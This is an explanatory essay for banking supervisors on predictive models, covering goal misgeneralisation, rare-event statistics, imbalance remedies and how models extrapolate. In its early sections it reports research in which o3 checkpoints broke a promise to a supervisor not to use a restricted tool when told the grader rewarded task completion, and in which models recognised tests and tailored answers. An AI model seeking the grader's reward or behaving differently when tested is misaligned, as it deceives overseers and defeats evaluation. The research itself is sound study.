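The program EURISKO won a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships, a trick the rules rewarded because they stated the objective badly. Danielsson and Uthemann report that Douglas Lenat, who created the program, said it had found "unrealistic loopholes that hadn't been foreseen". The organisers changed the rules after each of three victories and eventually told Lenat that he and his program were not welcome. An authority that corrects an objective one loophole at a time may have no more success than the organisers did.

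A model can learn the wrong goal even when its developers have stated the right one. Langosco and colleagues formally defined this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try actions and rewarding the ones that score well. In the best-known example, the model was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right. When the coin is moved, the model can still play well enough to get past the obstacles, but it keeps running to the right and may miss the coin.

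Ordinary testing can't reveal that a model is pursuing a proxy if the proxy matches the intended goal in every case tested. Let R(*x*) be the reward for the intended goal in case *x*, and R′(*x*) the reward for the proxy. If R(*x*) = R′(*x*) in every training case, a model that pursues the proxy has the same training score as one that pursues the goal. The two also tie on any withheld cases in which the equality holds, however many there are. Suppose that every bank with a serious inspection finding in an authority's records had also filed its accounts late. A model could learn to detect late filing, pass every test on those records, and then overlook the first badly run bank that filed on time.

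One remedy is to train on cases where the goal and the proxy differ, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that more varied training may reduce the problem. A few such cases might not be enough, though. Suppose the goal and the proxy differ in one training environment out of 100, and a model scores zero there and 100% in the others. Its average is 99%, so a training method that stops near the best possible average may stop at this model.

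*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that minimizes the largest shortfall from the best achievable result instead of maximizing the average result. In the example above, the largest shortfall is 100%, so the fault is obvious. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can survive training that approximately maximizes the average, but not training that approximately minimizes the largest shortfall. In grid-world experiments, minimizing the largest shortfall was more robust, though it did not always find the policy it should have in theory. Reviewers can apply the same idea without retraining the model by asking for the worst result in any group of cases as well as the average.

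Some proxies, such as the score itself, hold in every training environment, however varied. Language models now go through long reinforcement learning in which an automated grader marks their work. A model could learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which is usually also what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this in copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at several stages of one training run, before any safety training. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second version on documents that reversed the two preferences. Any difference in behaviour between the versions shows how much the model follows the grader.

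The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. A copy from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said that the grader rewards honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The tendency to side with the grader also rose over training across a set of coding tests, while other preferences changed comparatively little. These results are direct evidence that training for high scores can teach a model to pursue the score, but they come from one training run, mostly on coding tasks, and the trend varied from test to test. They don't show how a finished product with safety training would behave.

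Højmark and colleagues expect that more varied training alone will not remove this habit, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will still get full marks in the new environments. *Physics of RL*, a blog post built around a toy model, goes further and proposes that variety makes reward-seeking more likely. This can be consistent with the earlier finding about coins, because variety penalises a narrow habit that fails in many environments, such as running to the right, and so favours a general one that works in all of them.

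This problem matters if an authority wants advice from a language model and plans to test it with graded questions. It does not arise for a simple statistical model of bank failures, which has no representation of a grader. Telling a language model that the grader prefers a certain answer, to see whether it complies, is an unreliable test. Højmark and colleagues show examples in which models recognised such a set-up as a test and chose their answers accordingly, so the researchers changed what the models had learned instead of changing the prompt. An authority that cannot retrain a commercial model would have to ask the vendor for results of this kind.

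### Four checks on the objective

A reviewer can start before a model exists. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose asking whether the predictive task is legitimate and the data are suitable, and recording the answers. The checks below test such answers, using the example of the authority that can inspect 30 of its 120 banks each year.

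Several experienced supervisors should each rank the same 20 hypothetical banks by how much they need a visit, without consulting one another or seeing the model's ranking. The reviewer can then count how many of the 190 possible pairs of banks any two rankings put in the same order. Random rankings would agree on about half. If the supervisors agree with one another on 85% of pairs and the model agrees with them on only 60%, the model is probably ranking the banks by something else. If the supervisors agree with one another on only 60%, the purpose of the visits is not yet clear enough to judge a model by, and the head of supervision has to decide what the visits are for.

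The developers should also retrain the model on several plausible labels, as the health researchers did. For banks, these might be the number of breaches that inspectors found, the extra capital they demanded, and losses over the next three years. The reviewer then compares the 30 banks that each version ranks highest. If two versions share 27, the choice of label hardly matters, but if they share 15, half the year's visits depend on it. With only 20 serious findings on record, the list would change somewhat by chance even with the same label, so the developers should first measure that variation by retraining on random resamples of the data.

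For an early warning model, the reviewer should calculate usefulness over a range of *m*, since officials who can't agree on one value may still agree on a range. In the earlier example, the lower of the two thresholds is better whenever *m* is above 0.7. If all the officials would put *m* between 0.75 and 0.85, they can use the lower threshold without agreeing on an exact value. If some say 0.6 and others 0.8, their disagreement affects the choice, and they need to resolve it before anyone compares models. They should do this without knowing which model each value favours.

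The most direct check is to build cases in which the proxy and the goal conflict. For example, one hypothetical bank might be small and well capitalised, with many late and careless filings, while another might be large, with perfect filings but half its loans to a single property developer. If the purpose is to prevent harm, the model should rank the large bank first, but a model that has learned to count breaches will rank the small one first. A model that ranks by size alone would pass this test, so the set also needs pairs in which the smaller bank is more dangerous. The figures should be realistic both individually and in combination, staying within the range of real filings. Otherwise the model will be extrapolating, and a wrong answer may not be evidence about its goal. The authority should withhold the cases from the model's developers until the test, because a model trained on them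 could pass and still follow the proxy everywhere else.

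## Counting the events: how much a few cases can show

Once an authority has settled what a model should predict, it can count how often that event has happened. There are usually far fewer events than rows of data. Beutel and colleagues assembled 1,801 rows, each covering one country in one quarter, from 15 advanced economies between 1970 and 2016. Those rows contain only 22 systemic banking crises. Their best model is a logit model, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of indicators into a probability. It uses ten indicators, so it has about two crises per indicator to learn from.

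### Rows, crises and clusters

With a warning window of 5 to 12 quarters, each crisis supplies up to eight pre-crisis rows, for a total of 171 across all crises. The rows before any one crisis describe the same boom in the same country, and the figures change little from one quarter to the next. When Beutel and colleagues fitted the logit model to the whole dataset, it gave a warning in 119 of the 171 rows, a hit rate of about 70%. If the rows were independent, the 95% interval for the true hit rate (roughly, the range of rates consistent with the data) would run from 62% to 76%. If we count crises instead of rows, a similar hit rate would be 15 out of 22, and the interval would run from 45% to 86%.

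The crises are not independent of one another either. Seven of them began in 2007 or 2008, and Spain's followed in the first quarter of 2009. Another five, in Finland, France, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom, began in 1991. A model that picks up the credit boom before one crisis in such a cluster will probably pick it up before the others, so the later successes add little evidence. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry the same information. For a cluster of *n* crises it is

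*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the model's success in one crisis and its success in another. At ρ = 0.2, the eight crises of 2007–09 are worth 3.3 independent ones, and at ρ = 0.5 they are worth 1.8. Nobody can estimate ρ well from two clusters, so a reviewer should work out both extremes, with every crisis counted separately and with each cluster counted once.

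Suppose a model caught 18 of the 22 crises, including all those in the two clusters. The last column of the table is for a model that missed none.

| How the reviewer counts | Crises caught | 95% interval for the hit rate | Miss rate still possible if the model missed none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crisis separately | 18 of 22 | 60% to 95% | Up to 13% |
| 2007–09 as one event | 11 of 15 | 45% to 92% | Up to 18% |
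| 1991 as one event too | 7 of 11 | 31% to 89% | Up to 24% |

The last column comes from the chance of no misses in *n* independent crises, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true miss rate is *p*. For 22 crises, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 13%, so a model that misses one crisis in eight could still have a perfect record. Dividing 3 by the number of events gives nearly the same value of *p*.

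In this example all four misses lie outside the clusters, so the estimated hit rate falls as well as becoming less certain. Misses inside a cluster could have raised it. A reviewer therefore needs the list of crises caught and missed, not just the total. Estimating a hit rate near 80% to within ten percentage points either way would take about 60 independent crises.

Small counts make it even harder to tell which of two models is better. If one model catches 18 crises and another catches 15 of the same 18, they differ on only three. If the two models were equally good, all three differences would favor the same model a quarter of the time by chance. To reach the usual 5% significance level, one model would have to catch at least six crises that the other missed, and miss none that the other caught.

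Beutel and colleagues allow for clustering with a block bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data. They build each of their 1,000 versions from random blocks of eight consecutive quarters and keep all the countries together, so most of the 2007–09 crises enter or drop out as a group. The resulting 90% band for the logit model's usefulness on the data it was fitted to runs from 0.29 to 0.66. Developers who resample single rows will report a narrower band than the evidence supports. Even a block bootstrap can only draw on the crises already on record.

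### How many warnings would be right

An official who receives a warning wants to know the chance that it is right. This is the model's precision, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the model. Write *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false alarm rate and *b* for the base rate:

precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, report a model with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 18%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 country-years at two base rates. The first is one crisis year in 43, Danielsson and Uthemann's figure for a typical OECD country. The second is 95 pre-crisis years out of 1,249, from Bluwstein and colleagues' data.

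| Base rate | Correct warnings | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 43 (2.3%) | 19 | 176 | 10% |
| 95 in 1,249 (7.6%) | 61 | 166 | 27% |

About one warning in ten is right at the lower base rate, and just over one in four at the higher. The second figure is higher partly because Bluwstein and colleagues count a warning as right if a crisis follows within two years, so most crises supply two pre-crisis years. They also leave out the crisis years themselves, the four years after each crisis, both world wars and the later part of the Great Depression. These choices are reasonable for training a model, but an official asking only about next year should expect lower precision.

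The same effect appears within one study. When Beutel and colleagues fitted their logit model to all the data, 119 of its 416 warnings (29%) were right. In their forecasts from mid-2005 onwards, 45 of 80 (56%) were right. The hit and false alarm rates had improved a little, but most of the gain came from the larger share of pre-crisis quarters. The global financial crisis dominated the later period, and about 20% of its quarters were pre-crisis, twice the share in the full dataset. With the same hit and false alarm rates but a base rate of 1 in 43, 11% of warnings would be right.

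Overall accuracy is a poor guide when crises are rare. At the lower base rate, the model in the table is right in 82% of years, but a model that never warned would be right more often. Developers therefore often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen pre-crisis year a higher score than a randomly chosen quiet one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. Bluwstein and colleagues' best model has an AUC of 0.87.

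AUC is useful for comparing how well models rank cases, but it doesn't depend on the base rate, so a score of 0.87 is compatible with both precisions in the table. It also averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. At a base rate of 1 in 43, a model with an 80% hit rate would need a false alarm rate of 1.9% for half its warnings to be right. Thresholds that strict cover about a fiftieth of the width of the ROC curve, so a model can do badly there and still have a high AUC.

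Choosing the threshold to maximise a single combined score can also leave a model catching few of the rare cases. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) examines several such scores on data for 150,000 borrowers, about 6.7% of whom fell seriously behind on their payments. At the thresholds that most of the scores favoured, the models already caught few of these borrowers, and the hit rate dropped sharply after the researchers removed four fifths of the defaulters at random. Schutte, Pretorius and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of class imbalance in logistic regression models for low-default portfolios*, likewise found in simulations that classification worsened markedly as events became rarer, even when the indicators were just as informative. The best threshold also moved, so a threshold chosen where defaults are common shouldn't be reused where they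 are rare.

A warning with a precision of 10% can still be useful, because it raises the estimated chance of a crisis about fourfold, from 2.3% to nearly 10%. That may be enough to justify a cheap response. Reviewers should ask how many right and wrong warnings to expect per decade, since officials can judge that more easily than an AUC.

### Estimating a risk that has never materialised

Some records contain no events at all. A bank may have lent to governments or other banks for years without a default, and the obvious estimate of the default probability is then zero, which nobody believes. Pluto and Tasche (2004), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, propose using an upper bound instead. If *n* borrowers default independently, each with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no defaults is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound at confidence level γ is the largest *p* for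 which this chance is still at least 1 − γ:

*p* = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/*n*)

If no borrower defaults in a year, the upper bound on the annual default rate, at 90% confidence, is 2.3% for 100 borrowers and 0.23% for 1,000. The calculation is the same as for a model that missed no crises, with borrowers in place of crises.

Pluto and Tasche add what they call the most prudent estimation principle. Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers in its best grade, A, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, and none has defaulted. Grade A's borrowers alone give an upper bound of 2.3% on its default probability. But if the grades rank the borrowers correctly, A can't be riskier than B or C. The worst case for A is then that all three grades are equally risky, so the bank can pool all 800 borrowers, which lowers A's bound to 0.29%. For B, the bank can pool B and C, which gives 0.33%. For C, it can use only C's own borrowers,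 which gives 0.76%. Most of the improvement for grade A comes from assuming that the ranking is correct, which the bank cannot test without any defaults.

The independence assumption matters just as much. Borrowers share an economy, so they tend to survive together in a good year, and one such year provides less evidence about each of them than it would if they were independent. Pluto and Tasche model this by making the value of every borrower's assets depend partly on a common factor. They use a correlation of 12%, the lowest value for companies in the international capital rules of the time.

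| Upper bound for grade A, no defaults among 800 borrowers | 90% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One year, independent defaults | 0.29% | 0.86% |
| One year, correlated defaults | 0.86% | 5.29% |
| Five years, correlated defaults | 0.11% | 0.55% |

With this correlation, the 800 borrowers support the same 90% bound as about 270 independent ones would. At 99.9% confidence, they are equivalent to only about 130, because correlation matters most for the bad years that a cautious bank worries about. Five quiet years lower the 90% bound by a factor of nearly eight, because the common factor partly changes each year, whereas adding borrowers in the same year would leave it unchanged. This result depends on how strongly one year resembles the next, and Pluto and Tasche describe their own values as partly "a matter of taste".

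The bound also depends heavily on the confidence level. For grade A with independent defaults, it is 0.09% at 50% confidence and 0.86% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche argue for moderate levels, since the usual alternative, an average of past default rates, is also quite likely to be too low. Their method is already pessimistic in other ways. If three of the 800 borrowers default, none of them in grade A, the overall observed rate is 0.375%, but the 90% bound for grade A is 0.83% even with independent defaults.

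The bound mainly helps a reviewer by replacing "this has never happened" with a number whose assumptions are stated. The number is an upper limit on the average risk under conditions like those in the record. It does not show which borrower will default, and it can be too low if conditions change.

### Remedies that reuse the same events

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied data on pairs of countries since the Second World War. The pairs were at war in 1,042 of the 303,814 observations. Most of the other observations were of pairs such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, which have hardly any dealings with each other, let alone a reason to fight. King and Zeng show that the events carry most of the information, so researchers can keep every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs with little loss of precision. They rarely see a reason to collect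 more than two to five times as many non-events as events.

A model trained on a sample that overrepresents rare events will overstate their risk unless its developers correct for this. Suppose they train a logit model on equal numbers of pre-crisis and quiet years, when quiet years are actually 42 times as common. They then have to divide the model's odds by 42, so an output of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes about 9%.

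Sampling in this way adds no information by itself, but the money it saves can pay for collecting more data. Beutel and colleagues left out the debt service ratio, the share of borrowers' income spent on servicing debt, because including it would have meant losing about 400 rows and six crises. A central bank could have researchers reconstruct this ratio from archives for the 22 crises and a hundred quiet periods, whereas doing so for every quarter since 1970 would be too expensive. The two groups have to come from the same population, though. King and Zeng warn against comparing cancer patients from a local hospital with random members of the public, since the patients also differ in having sought treatment.

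King and Zeng's better-known point is that ordinary logit models underestimate rare probabilities. In their simplest case, with one indicator whose weight is already known, the estimated odds are too low by about 2% with 22 events and 9% with five. The bias grows when the model has to estimate more weights, so their correction is worth making. But with 22 crises, chance variation in the count alone moves the estimated odds by about 20% either way, and the correction does not remove this larger error.

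Allison, in *logistic regression for rare events*, recommends penalised likelihood, which pulls extreme weights towards zero. It still gives an answer when one indicator happens to separate every crisis from every quiet year, whereas ordinary logit estimation breaks down. Such separation can easily occur by chance with so few crises. The penalty amounts to a mild assumption that no indicator predicts perfectly, which is surely true of financial crises.

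Another common remedy is to give rare cases more weight. *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (2025), a tutorial on credit models, counts each default ten times and reports better models. Weighting can help if the developers care most about ranking borrowers or catching defaults. But counting each default ten times also multiplies the estimated odds by about ten, so a borrower with a true risk of 1% appears to have a risk of about 9% until someone divides the odds by ten. Training without weights also involves assumptions. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, logistic regression on extremely rare events behaves as if invented cases of a particular kind had been added to the rare class.

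Oversampling copies the rare cases, and a popular variant called SMOTE creates new ones by interpolating between a rare case and its nearest rare neighbours. Copying 22 crises ten times gives 220 rows. If a validator then treated 180 hits out of 220 as independent, the interval for the hit rate would shrink to between 76% and 87%, although the copies add no new information. A synthetic crisis halfway between Japan's in 1997 and Ireland's in 2008 adds no new evidence either, because it is a guess about what a crisis could look like. If developers create copies or synthetic cases before setting aside the test data, near-duplicates can end up in both the training and test data and inflate the test score.

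Recent evaluations give little reason to oversample when the user needs a probability. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which models without any correction had equal or better calibration in every scenario, meaning that their probabilities matched the observed frequencies at least as well. It also cites Andersen and colleagues, who found no systematic gain in ranking across ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. An earlier study of logistic regression, by Goorbergh and colleagues, found that moving the threshold improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms as much as resampling did. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-ran published clinical prediction tasks, found that resampling usually did not improve AUC and often made calibration worse. It also reports that SMOTE can generate patients with physically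 impossible combinations of laboratory values.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) is more favourable to SMOTE. Across five public datasets and two types of model built from many decision trees, it finds that SMOTE raised the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies by only 0.009, and that better ranking usually made up for this. Discarding common cases did far more damage, raising the gap from 0.008 to 0.395 on the most unbalanced dataset, which had 70 common cases for each rare one. Recalibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, removed up to 66% of the error, but it also needs real events, and an authority with 22 crises can hardly spare any. Dividing the odds by a fixed number does not undo SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are.

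### Remedies that bring in outside evidence

Pooling records across countries and decades adds real events. Bluwstein and colleagues use records for 17 countries going back to 1870, which contain 49 distinct crises after exclusions. If a model caught 39 of these, and the crises were independent, the interval for its hit rate would run from 66% to 90%. For 18 crises out of 22, the interval is 60% to 95%, so an extra century of data narrows it only from 35 percentage points to 24. Bluwstein and colleagues say that comparing models on forecasts alone would have low statistical power.

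Pooling relies on the assumption that crises in other periods or countries, such as those under the gold standard, resemble the next one at home. Beutel and colleagues tested a small part of this assumption by dropping the years before 1980, when governments controlled finance more tightly. The logit model's forecasts got worse, so in this case having more data helped more than having a more uniform sample. A reviewer can ask for a similar test that adds older or foreign cases in stages and checks each time whether forecasts for the authority's own country improve. With one or two domestic crises to check against, the result will often be inconclusive.

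Evidence can also come from a related measure. In *Back-testing credit risk parameters on low default portfolios*, Caprioli, Cavallari and colleagues (2025) combine the few observed government defaults with separate estimates of default risk, called expected default frequencies. These estimates add information to the extent that they have proved accurate elsewhere. The authority should see the result with and without them, because when no defaults are on record, the result will depend mostly on the estimates.

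Models pretrained on large numbers of synthetic tables are a newer option. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The latest pretrained models had the best average results without any retraining, and their advantage was largest when data were few or defaults rare. Synthetic data can therefore help when used to teach a model general patterns in tables, rather than as extra defaults. This is good evidence for portfolios with some defaults, because the study scored the methods against real outcomes. It is weaker evidence for banking crises, which are fewer and come in clusters, and using such a model would not narrow the intervals in the first table.

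Extreme value theory takes its evidence from large events that stopped short of disaster. For many kinds of loss, the amounts above a high threshold *u* approximately follow one family of curves:

P(loss > *u* + *y* | loss > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. An insurer with 50 storm losses above €10 million can fit both numbers and estimate the chance that a loss above that threshold will exceed €100 million, even if it has never had one that large. With σ at €5 million, that chance is about 1 in 2,060 if ξ is 0.2, and 1 in 100 if ξ is 0.5. With 50 losses, the standard error on ξ is about 0.2, so the insurer can't reliably tell these two values apart.

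The method makes good use of near misses, but it needs a graded measure such as money lost and cannot work from a list of crisis dates. It also assumes that the same process produces moderate and extreme losses, which may be reasonable for storms. In finance, however, Danielsson and Uthemann distinguish between risk that statisticians can measure from past prices and risk that arises when market participants react to one another, which becomes visible only under extreme stress. If ordinary losses come from bad luck and the largest come from everyone trying to sell at once, a curve fitted to the ordinary ones can badly understate the danger.

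## What different models return outside their training data

Extreme value theory requires an explicit assumption about losses larger than any on record. Other predictive models also contain an assumption about cases beyond their data, but the type of model determines it, and the developers may never have thought about it. Models that agree closely on every past case can therefore give very different predictions for the first case outside the range of their data.

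### One curve, three answers

Suppose an outcome *y* always equals *x*², and the training data cover *x* evenly from 0 to 10, without noise. The largest outcome in the data is 100. Someone asks for the outcome at *x* = 15, where the true value is 225.

Linear regression finds the straight line with the smallest average squared error, which here is *y* = 10*x* − 16.7. Its slope is the curve's average slope between 0 and 10, and it stays the same outside that range, so the line gives 133 at *x* = 15.

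A decision tree cuts the range of *x* into intervals and returns the average training outcome in each. If the intervals are 0.1 wide, the last one runs from 9.9 to 10 and its average is 99. Every larger *x* falls into that interval too, because the tree makes cuts only within the range of the training data. The tree therefore returns 99 for both 15 and 15,000. A random forest averages many trees, so its prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes and can't lie outside their range, as *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains. Boosted trees, which add up corrections from many small trees, also return a constant for every *x* beyond the last cut.

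Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is made of straight pieces, and each unit can add a bend. Training puts the bends where they reduce the error, which is mostly among the data, and after the last bend the output continues in a straight line. The true curve has a slope of 20 at *x* = 10, so a network that fits it closely will return about 200 at *x* = 15.

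| Model | Largest error between 0 and 10 | Answer at 15 | Answer at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 16.7 | 133 | 183 |
| Tree with intervals of 0.1 | 1.0 | 99 | 99 |
| ReLU network with a bend at each whole number | 0.25 | 195 | 290 |
| Fitted quadratic formula | 0 | 225 | 400 |

The tree fits the training data much better than the straight line does, but it is further from the truth at 15, and training error doesn't show this. A curve that levels off at 100, perhaps because a law caps the outcome there, would have produced the same data. The tree would then be almost right at 15, and the quadratic formula would be wrong by 125. Testing on randomly withheld cases doesn't help either, because the two curves are identical up to 10.

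Withholding the top of the range from training is more useful. If the developers train the same models on *x* from 0 to 8 and then test them at *x* = 10, the straight line gives 69, the tree 63 and the network 94, against a true value of 100. Weather researchers have run a test like this with tropical cyclones. This kind of test shows how each model extrapolates, but it can't show whether the curve keeps rising after 10.

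### When neural networks extrapolate correctly

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the output of ReLU networks follows a nearly straight line almost as soon as the inputs leave the training range. When they fitted straight lines to the output outside that range, the lines always explained more than 99% of its variation. They also proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network converges to a straight line along any direction from the origin if the network is infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. In their experiments, ordinary networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way.

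A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate correctly if the true relationship is a straight line, but Xu and colleagues show that the training data must also vary in every direction. If one input never changes in the training data, as when interest rates stay at zero throughout, the network may get even a simple proportional effect of that input wrong. Missing combinations of inputs are also a problem. If camels appear only in deserts in the training photographs, the data provide no way to separate the effect of the camel from that of the sand.

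The other approach is to build the right kind of curve into the network or its inputs. For example, finding the shortest route through a road network involves repeatedly taking a minimum, and a network with that step in its architecture can handle maps much larger than those it was trained on. Xu and colleagues point out that a flexible network may do well within the training range without the built-in step, because it can approximate the step there. Developers who compare designs by ordinary test scores may therefore see no benefit from the one that extrapolates better.

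### Newer models for tables and time series

Developers have since pretrained models for time series and for tables, and they call both foundation models. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the *x*² example. They turned mathematics problems into tables in which a program computes each outcome exactly, such as a price after discount and tax. They then trained nine methods on the lower outcomes and had them predict the highest fifth.

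On 100 tables made from school problems, each with about 100 training rows, only the foundation model TabPFN v2.5 predicted the high outcomes better than a constant guess at the average of the test answers. In the typical table, it explained 76% of the variation in the high outcomes, compared with 99.9% when the test rows were chosen at random. It got only 7.8% of the high outcomes exactly right. With sixteen times as many training rows, this share rose by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 22.5 points on random test rows. Few public decisions need exact answers, so the 76% is more relevant, and it is an improvement on tree models.

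In this experiment, every main input was within its training range in 82% of the test rows, even though nearly all the outcomes were higher than any in training. A reviewer who only checked each input against its training range would not have flagged most of these cases.

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested four foundation models, including TabPFN-3, the successor to TabPFN v2.5, on data from 316 physical equations. TabPFN-3 generally did best both inside and outside the sampled range, but its lead was smaller outside. When the four models had to extend a fading oscillation beyond the data, all of them stopped tracking it within about half a cycle. Their predictions settled near the oscillation's resting level, whereas those of a boosted-tree model stayed at the last value.

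Simple models can still outperform others when their assumption suits the task. *Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data* (2026) compares methods for estimating a sample's composition from the light it absorbs. On 23 datasets with outcomes outside the training range, the performance of every other method fell relative to that of a standard linear one. Absorption rises roughly in proportion to concentration, so a straight line is a good guess outside that range.

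Real cases can also be new because they come from another hospital or country. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of 11 models on 142 datasets, found that older methods still beat foundation models on such unseen groups. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer Prior Labs reports that the latest version of its foundation model narrows this gap. Tuned neural networks are still ahead overall on datasets with unseen groups or later dates, but the new model matches the best methods on those with up to 100,000 rows. Most supervisors' datasets on serious events are far smaller.

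Time-series models have a different weakness. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on patterns that should be easy to continue. The forecasts leaned towards the historical average and underestimated exponential growth. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) describes a similar failure with a series that had risen and then levelled off near 200. Google's TimesFM-3 forecast 128 for 48 steps ahead, and Chronos-2 forecast 146. A bias towards the average could explain this, but the study could not establish the cause.

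For early warning, the more worrying result is that the models made little use of leading indicators. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave the models a second series that was an exact advance copy of the one to forecast. On random walks, this reduced Chronos-2's error relative to a simple baseline only from 1.02 to 0.98. They also forecast the level of the Delaware River with and without readings from a second gauge 100 miles away. Changes appeared at the two gauges about 14 hours apart. Adding the second gauge cut the error of a linear model with 840 parameters by 24%, but cut Chronos-2's error by only 6%. Chronos-2 had been more accurate without the second gauge, so the two models ended up with almost the same error. Extra training on leading indicators improved Chronos-2's use of them, but training on all the test patterns together brought only marginal gains.

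### Why confidence can grow with distance

A model that returns probabilities usually computes a score first and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. With two possible outcomes, the usual formula is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

where *s* is the score. Suppose that a model of bank failure has the score *s* = 0.4(*x* − 5), where *x* is some measure of risk that ran from 0 to 10 in the training data. At *x* = 10 the probability of failure is 88%. At 15 it is 98%, and at 25 it is 99.97%, although no bank in the data came anywhere near 25. The straight line that gave 133 in the earlier example now produces near-certainty.

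Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that if you multiply all the values of almost any input by a large enough number, a ReLU network's confidence in one of the classes comes as close to 100% as you like. The proof requires that the network's output is made up of linear pieces, that the inputs can grow without limit, and that the scores of any two classes have different slopes in each piece. Hein and colleagues expect the last condition to hold for practically any normally trained network. The result does not apply directly to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness, or to the share of a bank's loans in arrears, which can't exceed 100%, but credit growth has no such limit.

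A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all scores by a constant. In the bank example, dividing by 2 only moves the point where the model reaches 98% from *x* = 15 to *x* = 25. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the model is highly confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near stored cases. These networks give every class about the same probability when an input is far from all stored cases. For ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues added meaningless images to the training data and trained the networks to give every class the same probability on them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score eventually exceeds the others as inputs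 move away from the data.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight sets of images or text that differed from the training data, for example sketches instead of photographs. As the inputs became less familiar, many networks' predictions tended to drift towards the best constant guess, which is the answer a model would give without any information about the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed constants dominated the output. There were exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. These results are compatible with Hein's theorem, because the theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit, while a sketch is unfamiliar without having larger numerical values.

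The best constant guess for an image classifier spreads probability over many classes, which looks suitably cautious, but for a crisis model it is the base rate of crises. If a network returned that rate, 2.3%, for an unprecedented boom, the output would look like a forecast for a normal year.

Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training rewards so that the constant guess is the cautious choice. In their experiments, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer scored 0. These values would not work for crises. If one year in 43 calls for a warning, always answering "no crisis" scores an average of 0.88, so that would be the constant guess. Declining would score better only if the penalty for missing a crisis were more than 42 points.

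### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Even two models of the same type, trained on the same data, can give different predictions outside it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary withheld data. The model developers get then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that determines the random steps in training.

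Researchers trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so they looked interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary test did not reliably predict which models would be most accurate on the pixelated images.

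A simple epidemic model shows how this can happen. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is how many days they stay infectious. If cases grow by 10% a day, β could be 0.3 and *D* 5, or β could be 0.15 and *D* 20. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the first gives a peak with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the second about 30%. More precise counts from the same weeks would hardly help tell them apart.

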